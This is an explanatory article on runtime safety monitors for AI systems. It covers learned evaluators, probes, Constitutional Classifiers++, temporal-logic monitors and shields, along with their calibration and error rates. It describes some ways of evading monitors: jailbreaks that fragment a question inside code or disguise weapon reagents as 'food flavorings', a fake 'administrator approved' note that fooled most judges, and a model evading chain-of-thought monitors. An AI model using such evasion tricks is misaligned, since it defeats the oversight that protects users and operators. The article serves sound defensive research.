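# Runtime safety monitors for AI systems: combining learned evaluators, logic monitors and shields

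## What are learned evaluators, logic monitors and shields?

A runtime safety monitor watches an AI system in operation and can raise an alarm, block an action or replace it with another. Engineers add these monitors to chatbots, drones, aircraft, robots, and language-model agents that send email or move money, because nobody can fully check a learned system before its release. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, points out that a learning agent's behaviour is unknown in advance and often partly random, so even a safe agent could not be verified beforehand.

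Most runtime monitors belong to one of three families. A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores how likely an input, output or action is to be unsafe. A logic monitor is a program derived from a formal rule; it reads the record of what the system has done and reports whether the rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. A shield uses a model of the system's environment to determine which actions leave the system able to stay safe, and replaces or removes the rest.

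### Proposals, traces and the gate

All three families start from the same picture of the system they watch. The system receives an observation and proposes an action, the action changes the environment, and the changed environment supplies the next observation. A drone's action might be to fly north for one second. A language-model agent's action is usually a tool call, a structured request to outside software such as an email program. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, write the loop as

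$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$

where $s_t$ is everything about the situation at step $t$ that matters for the future (for a language model, the conversation so far and the state of its tools), $a_t$ is the action, and $\xi_t$ is whatever the system does not control, such as the user's next message. The ordered record of states, actions or tool calls so far is the trace.

The gate is the point just before an action takes effect, where a monitor can still intervene. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper on tool-using agents, describes a gate that can allow a proposed action, block it, or substitute another. The decision depends on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and any scores from a learned model. The fallback is whatever takes over when the gate rejects a proposal. An email agent's fallback can be to do nothing, but a drone needs some manoeuvre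 because it is still in the air when it has no command.

Detecting a violation is different from preventing one. If a program reads the trace after an agent has sent a forbidden email, it can report the violation, which may help with the cleanup, but it can't stop the email. If the same program runs before the email is sent, it can check the trace with the proposed email added and block the email if it breaks a rule. This difference is easy to overlook with a text-only chatbot, because a filter that scores a finished reply can still withhold it before the user reads it. Ramnauth and colleagues observe that many safeguards for language models work after the fact in this way. That approach is poorly suited to agents whose actions take effect immediately.

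Even the gate can act too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. Past a certain point, braking can't stop the car in time, although it has not yet gone over the edge and so has broken no rule. The car has to slow down long before anything abnormal shows in the trace. According to a 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, most work on monitoring running programs uses only the trace. That is good enough for most software, but with a learning agent, such a monitor may flag the problem only once the violation is unavoidable.

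### What each family needs

A learned evaluator scores a piece of behaviour, such as a user's message, a model's reply or a proposed tool call. It may be a classifier, a probe that reads the monitored model's internal activations, or a second language model acting as a judge. Its makers need examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe how Meta built such an evaluator. They took opening prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, generated replies with one of Meta's own models, and had an in-house red team (people who normally attack a system to find its faults) label 13,997 pairs of prompt and reply against six categories of harm. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters on three quarters of the data. The resulting model reads a written policy and a conversation and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the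 probability of that first word is the score.

Those labels cover the six categories very unevenly, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and 89 under suicide and self-harm. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can swap in other categories without retraining. An operator can also skip the training and prompt an ordinary language model to rate each action from 0 to 100, as Ray does, but still needs labelled cases to measure how often the ratings are wrong.

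A logic monitor checks the trace against a rule, event by event, and returns a verdict. It needs no training data, but someone has to write the rule in a formal language such as temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule is built from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on an action or a state, such as "the recipient is on the approved list". Someone also has to instrument the system so that each relevant event reaches the monitor. Anyone who doubts a verdict can replay the trace against the rule by hand. The obvious weakness is that the monitor misses any harm nobody wrote a rule for.

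A shield takes the current state, and in one version also the agent's proposed action, and outputs only safe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two placements. A pre-shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield comes after the agent and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both require a formal specification of what counts as safe and a model of the environment, which an algorithm uses to work out the states from which safety can no longer be guaranteed. The model can leave out details that don't affect safety. For a drone that must not hit buildings, it has to cover position and wind but can ignore the temperature and the drone's destination. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it must include every behaviour of the real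 environment that affects safety, and may include some that never occur.

### An assistant with three policies

Ray works with an example that is useful for comparing the families. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email to a recipient and one that transfers an amount of money. It has three policies to keep:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
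- Its transfers to any one recipient must never add up to more than a fixed cap in a day.
- After the user revokes access, it must send nothing further.

The cap needs one counter for each combination of recipient and day. When the assistant proposes a transfer, the monitor adds the amount to the right counter and compares the sum with the cap. Suppose the cap is 500 dollars and the assistant has already sent Maria 300 and then 150 today. The gate would refuse another 100, which would bring the total to 550, but would allow 50. The revocation policy needs only a flag, which switches on when the user revokes access and makes the gate refuse every send from then on. Neither check requires judgement, but both depend on correct inputs. If the assistant could set the date, it could get a fresh cap at any time. Ray stipulates that the day must come from a trusted clock.

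The policy on personal data combines two predicates: whether Maria is on the approved list, and whether the email contains personal data. The first needs only a lookup. The second is harder, because a text pattern will find a card number but not "the tenant in flat 4, the one on chemotherapy", which identifies a person without naming them. Catching that requires judging what the sentence means, and at the speed of an automated assistant this is usually done by a learned evaluator with a threshold on its score. The result is a learned predicate. The rule uses it like any other yes-or-no test, but it can be wrong, and then the rule gives the wrong verdict even if the rule itself is well written.

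Even so, all three policies are safety properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so every violation shows in some finite stretch of the trace. The transfer that takes Maria's total to 550 completes a violation, and nothing the assistant does later can undo it. The same is true of a leaked email, even if the evaluator judged it harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues give two engineering examples: the water in a tank must never fall below one litre, and a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds.

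By contrast, no finite trace can prove a violation of the requirement that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because the assistant might still confirm later. Ray proves that no gate can enforce this requirement when payments are irreversible. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run in which the confirmation would have followed. Adding a one-hour deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a finite trace can then show that the hour passed without a confirmation. However, a gate that can only refuse actions still cannot make the confirmation happen.

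Two numbers describe how often a monitor at the gate goes wrong. The miss rate is the share of violating actions that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it stops or alters. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 emails to unapproved recipients, of which 20 contain personal data. An evaluator that passes 2 of those 20 and stops 49 of the other 980 has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%. Even with this low false-block rate, 49 of the 67 emails it blocks, nearly three in four, are harmless.

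Neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate means much alone, because a gate can get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false-block rate of zero by allowing everything. The rates also depend on the mix of emails, so a clinic and a hardware shop using the same evaluator at the same threshold could get different results. Both rates are zero for the counter and the flag when their inputs are correct.

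None of the three policies really needs a shield. When the gate refuses an email or a transfer, the assistant is as compliant as it was before, so the gate can wait until the assistant proposes a violation. Ray's formal model treats a blocked action as having no external effect, though Ray acknowledges that this simplification leaves out delays, retries and whatever the agent proposes next. The car near the cliff has no such neutral option, because it keeps rolling even if a monitor refuses every command. This is the kind of case where a model of the environment is worth building.

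### Where the three families come from

Logic monitors come from runtime verification, the practice of checking a running program against a stated property. The name dates from a workshop in 2001, but the practice is older. Some of the early work was done at NASA's Ames Research Center, on software for spacecraft, rovers and avionics. Parallel research tried to enforce properties as well as check them. Some of these methods halted the program at a violation, and others held actions back until they had proved safe.

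Neither approach suits a circuit that must produce an output at every tick. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for such hardware. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller's sensors, pedestrian buttons and timing tricks may make it too complex to verify, but the critical safety requirements can be written as three short properties. The two roads must never both have a green light, both must have a red light when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have a red light for an interval before green switches from one road to the other. The shield changes the controller's output only when it would break one of these properties, and then as little as possible. Bloem and colleagues require minimum interference as well as correctness because a shield that kept every light red would satisfy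 all three properties but stop traffic.

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at the AAAI conference in 2018. Shields are especially attractive here because they work during training as well as afterwards, and an agent in training tries actions whose consequences it has not yet learned.

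Guard models for language models are the newest of these tools. Developers could already screen chatbots with the moderation services that websites use for comments and posts, but Inan and colleagues found these a poor fit. The services did not separate the risk in a user's request from the risk in the assistant's answer. Each enforced one fixed policy, and customers could not fine-tune them. Llama Guard, which Meta released with open weights in December 2023, was an early attempt to use a language model instead.

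### "Shield", "supervisor" and "guardrail"

Robotics, formal methods and language-model research developed their vocabularies separately, so some terms have different meanings across these fields. Ramnauth and colleagues clarify two of them, "shielding" and "supervisory control". Roboticists use "shielding" for any online filter that intercepts a controller's action and changes it only as much as safety requires. In formal methods, "shield" may have the narrower meaning of a controller that software has synthesised from a temporal logic specification. "Supervisory control" in robotics means pairing a capable but uncertified controller with a verified one and switching to the verified one when safety is at risk, as in the Simplex architecture. In language-model work, a "supervisor" is often just a second model that criticises the first, and neither model is certified.

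"Guardrail" is the loosest of the three words. Ray uses it for a monitor that inspects a proposed action before it runs. Ramnauth and colleagues use it for almost anything that keeps a model's behaviour within limits, including training, prompting and the moderation of finished outputs. A reader of both papers could easily mistake a claim about one kind of guardrail for a claim about the other. Ray also counts a gate that checks actions before they run as a kind of shield, although the gate need not use a model of the environment.

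From here on, "shield" means only a component that uses a model of the environment to keep the system in states from which it can still stay safe. A gate that applies a written rule to the trace, up to and including the proposed action, is a logic monitor, even if its makers call it something else. A model that critiques another model's behaviour is a learned evaluator. "Supervisor" and "guardrail" appear only where a named work or product uses them.

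## How does a learned evaluator decide, and what can its score guarantee?

A learned evaluator outputs a score, and the gate blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold. Any guarantee about the evaluator depends on how that threshold is chosen. Several kinds of model can produce the score, and they differ in what inputs they take and how much compute they use.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and judge models

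Fine-tuned classifiers such as Llama Guard are language models trained further on labelled examples. Anthropic has built others, called Constitutional Classifiers, to stop people from using its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company generates synthetic training conversations from a "constitution" of plain-language rules, such as that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals.

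A classifier trained on one kind of harm may do badly on another. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's model, on a hand-made set of tool calls. It caught 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the compliant calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads, it caught only 54% of the attackers' instructions, with a false-block rate of 10%. Llama Guard learned to recognize categories of harmful content, and an instruction to forward someone's files may not fit any of them.

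A judge model is an ordinary language model that works from a prompt alone. Ray's prompt asks how likely the action is to violate "a safety, security, privacy, authorization, or financial-control policy". Ray divides the judge's rating by 100 to get the score, and uses 0.5 when the reply is garbled or the model refuses. An operator can change the policy by editing the prompt, which makes judges the easiest evaluators to adapt. They are also among the evaluators that need more computation, because every action requires running a second language model.

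Some judges also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. This may be getting less useful. In its September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, although it notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects the trend to continue as models scale, based on two admittedly imperfect proxies.

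### Probes

A probe avoids the cost of a second model. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write the estimated probability of harm after token $t$ as

$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$

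where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at that token, $W$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The sum before squeezing is the logit. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

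Training a probe is harder than running one because each label covers a whole exchange between user and model, but the probe has to give a score after every token so that the gate can cut off a reply midway. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful once and harmless once, and the probe would learn to score it at 50%.

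Cunningham and colleagues make two changes. First, they average the logit over the latest 16 tokens, giving $\bar{z}_t$, so that one odd token can't get a whole reply flagged. Second, they weight the training error at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}$, with the constant $\tau$ set to 1. The harmless opening has a low score and therefore almost no weight, so rating it as harmless adds little to the training error. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange has a large weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm would end the reply. In operation, they replace the 16-token average with a running average that gradually discounts older tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

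The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They set every evaluator's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse.

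Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. Results on a fixed set of old jailbreaks are weak evidence for this, because new attacks can adapt to the probe that reads those activations.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Failures in a car or a drone often start with perception, when a neural network misreads a camera image and every later decision builds on the mistake. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out that a network's tested accuracy holds only for data distributed like its training and validation data. In one of their examples, software that finds polyps in medical images found significantly fewer of them when the clinic or the lighting changed.

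The correct answer is not available at runtime to check the network's output against, so many monitors instead measure how unfamiliar the input is. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of unfamiliarity. The input may show something the network has no category for, such as a dog, so any answer it gives will be wrong. Fog or a faulty sensor may degrade the image of a familiar object. An object may also belong to a known category but look unlike the training images, as an overturned truck does.

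One type of detector uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds an unfamiliar image badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy raises an alarm. Another type compares the monitored network's activations $\phi(x)$ for an image $x$ with those for the training images of each class $c$. It may use the Mahalanobis distance

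$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)}$

where $\mu_c$ is the average for the class and $\Sigma$ records how much the activations normally vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training images hardly differed.

The simplest detectors use the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class a raw score, and the softmax function turns those scores into percentages. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If a two-class network gives one image raw scores of 10 and 5 and another image 1 and −4, it has 99.3% confidence in the first class for both, even though its response to the second image is much weaker. The energy score, $-\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$ for raw scores $f_k$, also reflects the overall size of the scores, and is about −10 for the first image and −1 for the second.

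None of these methods measures danger directly. Ferreira and colleagues stress that a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so they prefer to judge a detector by how many wrong predictions it catches. Even a wrong prediction may be harmless, since failing to see an obstacle is dangerous only at some speeds and distances. It is also unclear which detectors work best. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results across the literature, and in their own earlier comparison, several methods did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

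### Thresholds, ROC curves and the best possible test

Whatever produces the score $s$, the threshold $\theta$ determines both error rates:

$\text{miss}(\theta) = P(s < \theta \mid \text{violating}), \quad \text{false-block}(\theta) = P(s \ge \theta \mid \text{compliant})$

Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more compliant actions. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every threshold. People often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC). The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant action, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

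A judge with a high AUC can still have a poor trade-off between missing violations and blocking compliant actions. To check the theory, Ray simulates a judge whose scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for compliant actions and 2.5 for violations. This judge has an AUC of 0.96, but it has to block 20% of compliant actions to miss only 5% of violations, and 43% to miss only 1%. Ray therefore recommends setting a target for both rates together, such as at most 10% false blocks at a miss rate of 5%.

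Could a cleverer rule get more out of the same scores? Sometimes, but there is a limit. For each possible score, or whatever else the evaluator has observed, one can compare how often it occurs among violations with how often it occurs among compliant actions:

$\Lambda(s) = \dfrac{P(s \mid \text{violating})}{P(s \mid \text{compliant})}$

A likelihood-ratio test blocks when this ratio is above a cut-off, and may have to decide at random when the ratio equals the cut-off. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule using the same information has a lower false-block rate at the same miss rate. If a higher score always means a higher ratio, a threshold on the score is already the best test.

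Higher scores from a judge don't always mean a violation is more likely. Suppose a judge gives a score of 95 to any email that mentions a hospital, which covers 4% of violating emails and 4% of harmless ones, and a score of 80 to 20% of violating emails and 2% of harmless ones. The share of violating emails divided by the share of harmless ones is 1 at a score of 95 and 10 at a score of 80, so the best test would block emails that score 80 first.

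To get past this limit, the evaluator needs more information. Ray shows how much this can matter using 123 pairs of tool calls. The call and all the text are identical within each pair, but in one version the instruction comes from the user, and in the other it comes from untrusted tool output and so carries no authority. An evaluator that reads only the call can do no better than chance. Given the context, a judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs, gave both versions the same score in 6 and got 1 wrong. With the same context, a judge with 3 billion parameters gave equal scores in 108 pairs. More information can't make the best possible test worse, but it doesn't guarantee how well a particular model with a particular prompt will perform.

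### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system from January 2026 combines most of these components. The first Constitutional Classifiers used one model to screen the user's prompt and another to screen Claude's reply. They required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around them. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and ask Claude to reassemble it. An attacker could also have Claude disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the second model, which screened the reply without the prompt, would classify it as harmless.

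These tricks make the model's answers worse as well as harder to detect. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but two such attacks reduced its score to 49% and 32%. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that degrade the answers even less.

An exchange classifier is a single model that reads both sides of the conversation. It screens the prompt first, then rereads it with the growing reply as Claude writes. In testing, paid red-teamers looked for one strategy that would work on eight weapons-related questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight that were at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many of these vulnerabilities per query as with the older design,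 but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier for the final decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check, but any attack it misses never reaches the larger classifier. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

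If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about a third of a unit. The large classifier runs on 10% of exchanges, so the average is $\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$ units per exchange. The first stage accounts for $0.33/0.43$, or 77%, of this, which matches the reported figure. Running the large classifier on every exchange would take 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report a 5.4-fold reduction overall and attribute a threefold reduction to the updated large classifier alone. Multiplying 3 by 2.3 gives nearly 7, so the rounded figures are not quite consistent, although the overall reduction is clearly large.

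With the first stage making up three quarters of the bill, the obvious next step was to make that stage cheaper. In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then rests on both scores:

$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$

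Keeping the probe's score in the sum helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the stored jailbreaks their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair let through fewer attacks than either did alone. (The same reasoning is one motive for combining monitors from different families.)

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
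|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the computation that the single exchange classifier needs. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals in a shadow deployment during December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic in parallel with normal service. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe would escalate about 5,500 and the system would refuse about 50. Anthropic describes this 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but it is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, which may include some real attacks. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the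 false-block rate can't be much higher than 0.05%.

The evidence on robustness is less clear. In over 1,700 hours of testing the final system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that got it to answer all eight questions in the required detail. That is impressive, but one or two finds per system are too few to rank the systems reliably. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If finds were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues made the later tests tougher by raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving red-teamers sample questions with the marking criteria.

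Such a programme can miss universal jailbreaks, so relying on it alone is risky. Participants found none for the cascade without probes, but experts working outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also report that ordinary bugs in the software around the classifiers sometimes worked as jailbreaks, regardless of how good the classifiers were.

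### How errors add up over a run

The gate checks an agent many times during a long task, so even a small error rate can make at least one error likely. If the false-block rate is $\alpha$ and the errors are independent, the chance that the gate blocks at least one of $H$ compliant actions is $1-(1-\alpha)^H$. With a false-block rate of 1%, the gate would interrupt about 63% of runs made up of 100 compliant actions, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. To interrupt only 5% of these runs, it would need a false-block rate of about 0.05%.

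Independence is a strong assumption. An evaluator that misreads medical vocabulary in one email will probably misread it in the next, so its errors may cluster in a few runs. With the same 1% error rate per action, anywhere from 1% of runs (if all the errors fell in the same runs) to 100% (if every run had exactly one) could be interrupted.

Misses accumulate in the same way. Ray gives the chance of at least one missed violation in a run of $H$ actions as $1-(1-q\beta)^H$, where $q$ is the share of proposals that violate the policy and $\beta$ is the miss rate. If 1% of proposals are violations and the evaluator misses 10% of them, about 9.5% of 100-action runs will contain a missed violation. If an attacker controls the agent and every proposal is a violation, the same evaluator will almost certainly miss at least one in a run of that length.

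### What calibration can guarantee

A measured miss rate describes the examples that someone happened to test. Conformal calibration turns such examples into a guarantee about the next case, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. Ray's version works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ actions that people have labelled as violations, and score each one.
2. Choose a target miss rate $\tau$ and compute $k = \lfloor (n+1)\tau \rfloor$, rounding down.
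3. Set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest score, and block anything that scores at least that much. If $k$ is 0, block everything.

Suppose there are 99 labelled violations and the target miss rate is 5%. Then $k$ is 5, and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The evaluator misses a new violation only if its score falls below this threshold, which would put it among the five lowest of all 100 violations. If the new violation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, this happens at most 5% of the time. This bound holds however accurate the evaluator is, but a very inaccurate evaluator ends up with a threshold so low that it blocks nearly everything.

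The "equally likely" step assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new violations together would not change the probabilities. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. Only the violations have to be exchangeable, so the assumption still holds if the number of harmless emails the assistant sends changes. A new type of violation breaks it, and an agent that changes its next proposals after being blocked may break it too. Ray examines that second case separately with a live gate.

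The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With 99 independently drawn examples and a 5% target, about one set in ten will give a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds 8%. The operator cannot tell from the guarantee whether their set is one of these.

For a whole run, the simplest approach is to divide the target by the number of steps. To keep the chance of any missed violation in a 20-step run below 5%, each step gets a target of 0.25%, and $k$ is 0 unless there are at least 399 labelled violations. Another option is to calibrate on whole runs, counting a run as a failure if any violation in it gets through. This avoids dividing by 20 but requires labelled runs that are exchangeable with future ones.

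### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges, including small and large open models, commercial models and Llama Guard 3. Each judge scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. The AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and bigger models were not consistently better. Most differences between judges were too small to confirm with 132 items, so the data show neither a clear winner nor a tie. The wording of the prompt mattered little for the stronger models that Ray checked. For the weakest judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the AUC varied across three wordings from 0.65 to 0.50, and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

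These scores may understate how well the judges could perform in deployment, because the judges received only the instructions, without the surrounding conversation or tool output. An instruction to book a hotel, for example, looks the same whether the user or an attacker wrote it.

With a target miss rate of 5%, the calibration procedure set all 23 judges to block everything. The sample size alone is enough to explain this, so the result doesn't show that the judges are useless. With $n$ labelled violations, the procedure can't certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$ except by blocking everything. For all 35 violations that floor is $1/36$, or 2.8%, which is below the 5% target. But Ray calibrated on half the data and tested on the other half. Each half had only 17 or 18 violations, which puts the floor at 5.3% or higher. A 5% target requires at least 19 violations in the calibration half.

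A perfect judge would therefore have produced the same result. On Ray's smaller hand-made set, a nearly perfect judge, with an AUC of 0.998, also had to block everything at the 5% target. At a 10% target, it blocked only 4% of compliant actions.

More data would not have made the judges useful on AgentDojo, however. At a 10% target, half the data is enough to set a threshold, which is the lowest score among the violations in that half. For Gemma 2, an open Google model with an AUC of 0.813, this threshold blocked 78% of compliant instructions. Calibrating on all 35 violations at a 5% target would put the threshold at the lowest score in the whole set, which can't be higher than the lowest in either half, so the false-block rate would be about 78% or more. The small sample explains the "block everything" result, but a larger one would have shown that achieving a low miss rate with this judge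 on these items means blocking most compliant instructions.

### Manipulated inputs

A calibration made on ordinary inputs does not hold for inputs that someone has manipulated, however many ordinary examples it used. The guarantee requires new violations to resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker is trying to produce violations that score lower.

Ray measures the damage with a robustness margin, $\eta$. This is the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause by changing what the judge reads within some limit, such as adding 16 tokens, while the action itself stays the same. If $\bar{\eta}$ is the largest such margin at any threshold, a gate calibrated to let violations through in at most a share $\delta$ of runs can, under attack, do so in up to

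$\min\{1,\; \delta + H\bar{\eta}\}$

of them, where $H$ is the number of steps. Over 20 steps, a margin of just one percentage point could raise the guaranteed ceiling from 5% to 25%.

The operator can compensate by calibrating to a stricter per-step target, $\delta/H - \bar{\eta}$, but only if the margin $\bar{\eta}$ is smaller than $\delta/H$. Ray's measurements suggest that it often isn't. A 16-token note claiming that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5. Gemma 2 went from missing 23% of violations to missing 80%. The other three judges, two of them Claude models, showed no clear change.

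The margin might be smaller at other thresholds. But the correction needs an upper limit on the effect of any permitted change, and a test with one note gives only a lower limit. Ray lists how to establish the upper limit as an open problem.

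## How does a logic monitor turn a written rule into a verdict?

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can look up orders, request approval and issue refunds, and the shop's rule is "no refund before approval". Someone first translates the rule into predicates and a formula. Software then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the agent's trace one action at a time and gives a verdict after each.

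### From an English rule to a formula

The refund rule needs two predicates. $\text{approve}$ is true at a step where the agent obtains approval, and $\text{refund}$ is true at a step where it issues a refund. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give rule-writers a fixed list of predicates to choose from. Some test a single fact, such as which tool the agent is calling, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether the caller holds a permission. Others compare a running quantity with a fixed bound, such as the number of transfers so far. Ordinary code evaluates all of them, so the same trace always gives the same answers. (Rules that depend on a learned predicate lose this property.)

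Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, connects the predicates across time. It adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not" ($\neg$):

- $X\,p$ ("next") means that $p$ holds at the next step.
- $F\,p$ ("eventually") means that $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $G\,p$ ("always") means that $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $p\;U\;q$ ("until") means that $q$ holds now or at some later step, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

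The original linear temporal logic describes infinite runs, but an agent's session ends. In the finite version of the logic, each formula is either true or false at that point.

An obvious first attempt at the refund rule is $\neg\text{refund}\;U\;\text{approve}$. It is too strict, because "until" requires the approval to come at some point. A customer who only wanted to know the opening hours would leave the rule broken. The version that matches the English allows for sessions without any refund:

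$(\neg\text{refund}\;U\;\text{approve}) \;\vee\; G\,\neg\text{refund}$

Xiao and colleagues use a formula of this shape for "refund only after a policy check". Another of their examples, which also limits refunds to 42 dollars, does require an approval to occur. A policy document can reasonably be read either way, so whoever writes the formula has to choose.

Even the corrected formula may be looser than the shop intended, because a single approval permits every later refund, including refunds on other orders. To block those, the rule has to compare the order number in the refund with the one in the approval.

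### Running the automaton

An automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads the trace. The refund rule needs three:

- **Waiting** is the starting state. An approval moves the automaton to Approved, a refund moves it to Violated, and any other action leaves it where it is.
- **Approved** is final, because no later action can break the rule.
- **Violated** is also final, because no later action can repair it.

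Suppose the agent looks up an order, tries to issue a refund, obtains approval and then tries again. The table traces the automaton through these four actions, first in an unsupervised recorded run and then at a gate.

| Step | Proposed action | State after it, recorded run | State after it, at the gate | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Waiting | Waiting | Allow |
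| 2 | Refund | Violated | Waiting | Block |
| 3 | Obtain approval | Violated | Approved | Allow |
| 4 | Refund | Violated | Approved | Allow |

At step 2 the gate tests the refund on the automaton, finds that it leads to Violated, and blocks it. Because the refund never happened, the gate returns the automaton to Waiting. ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, then sends the agent a short message naming the rule and the missing step, such as checking the policy first.

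Separate code outside the automaton does the counting. For the rule "at most two transfers", this code adds one at each transfer, compares the count with 2, and passes the automaton only the result, true or false. If the automaton did the counting itself, a limit of 10,000 transfers would need more than 10,000 states.

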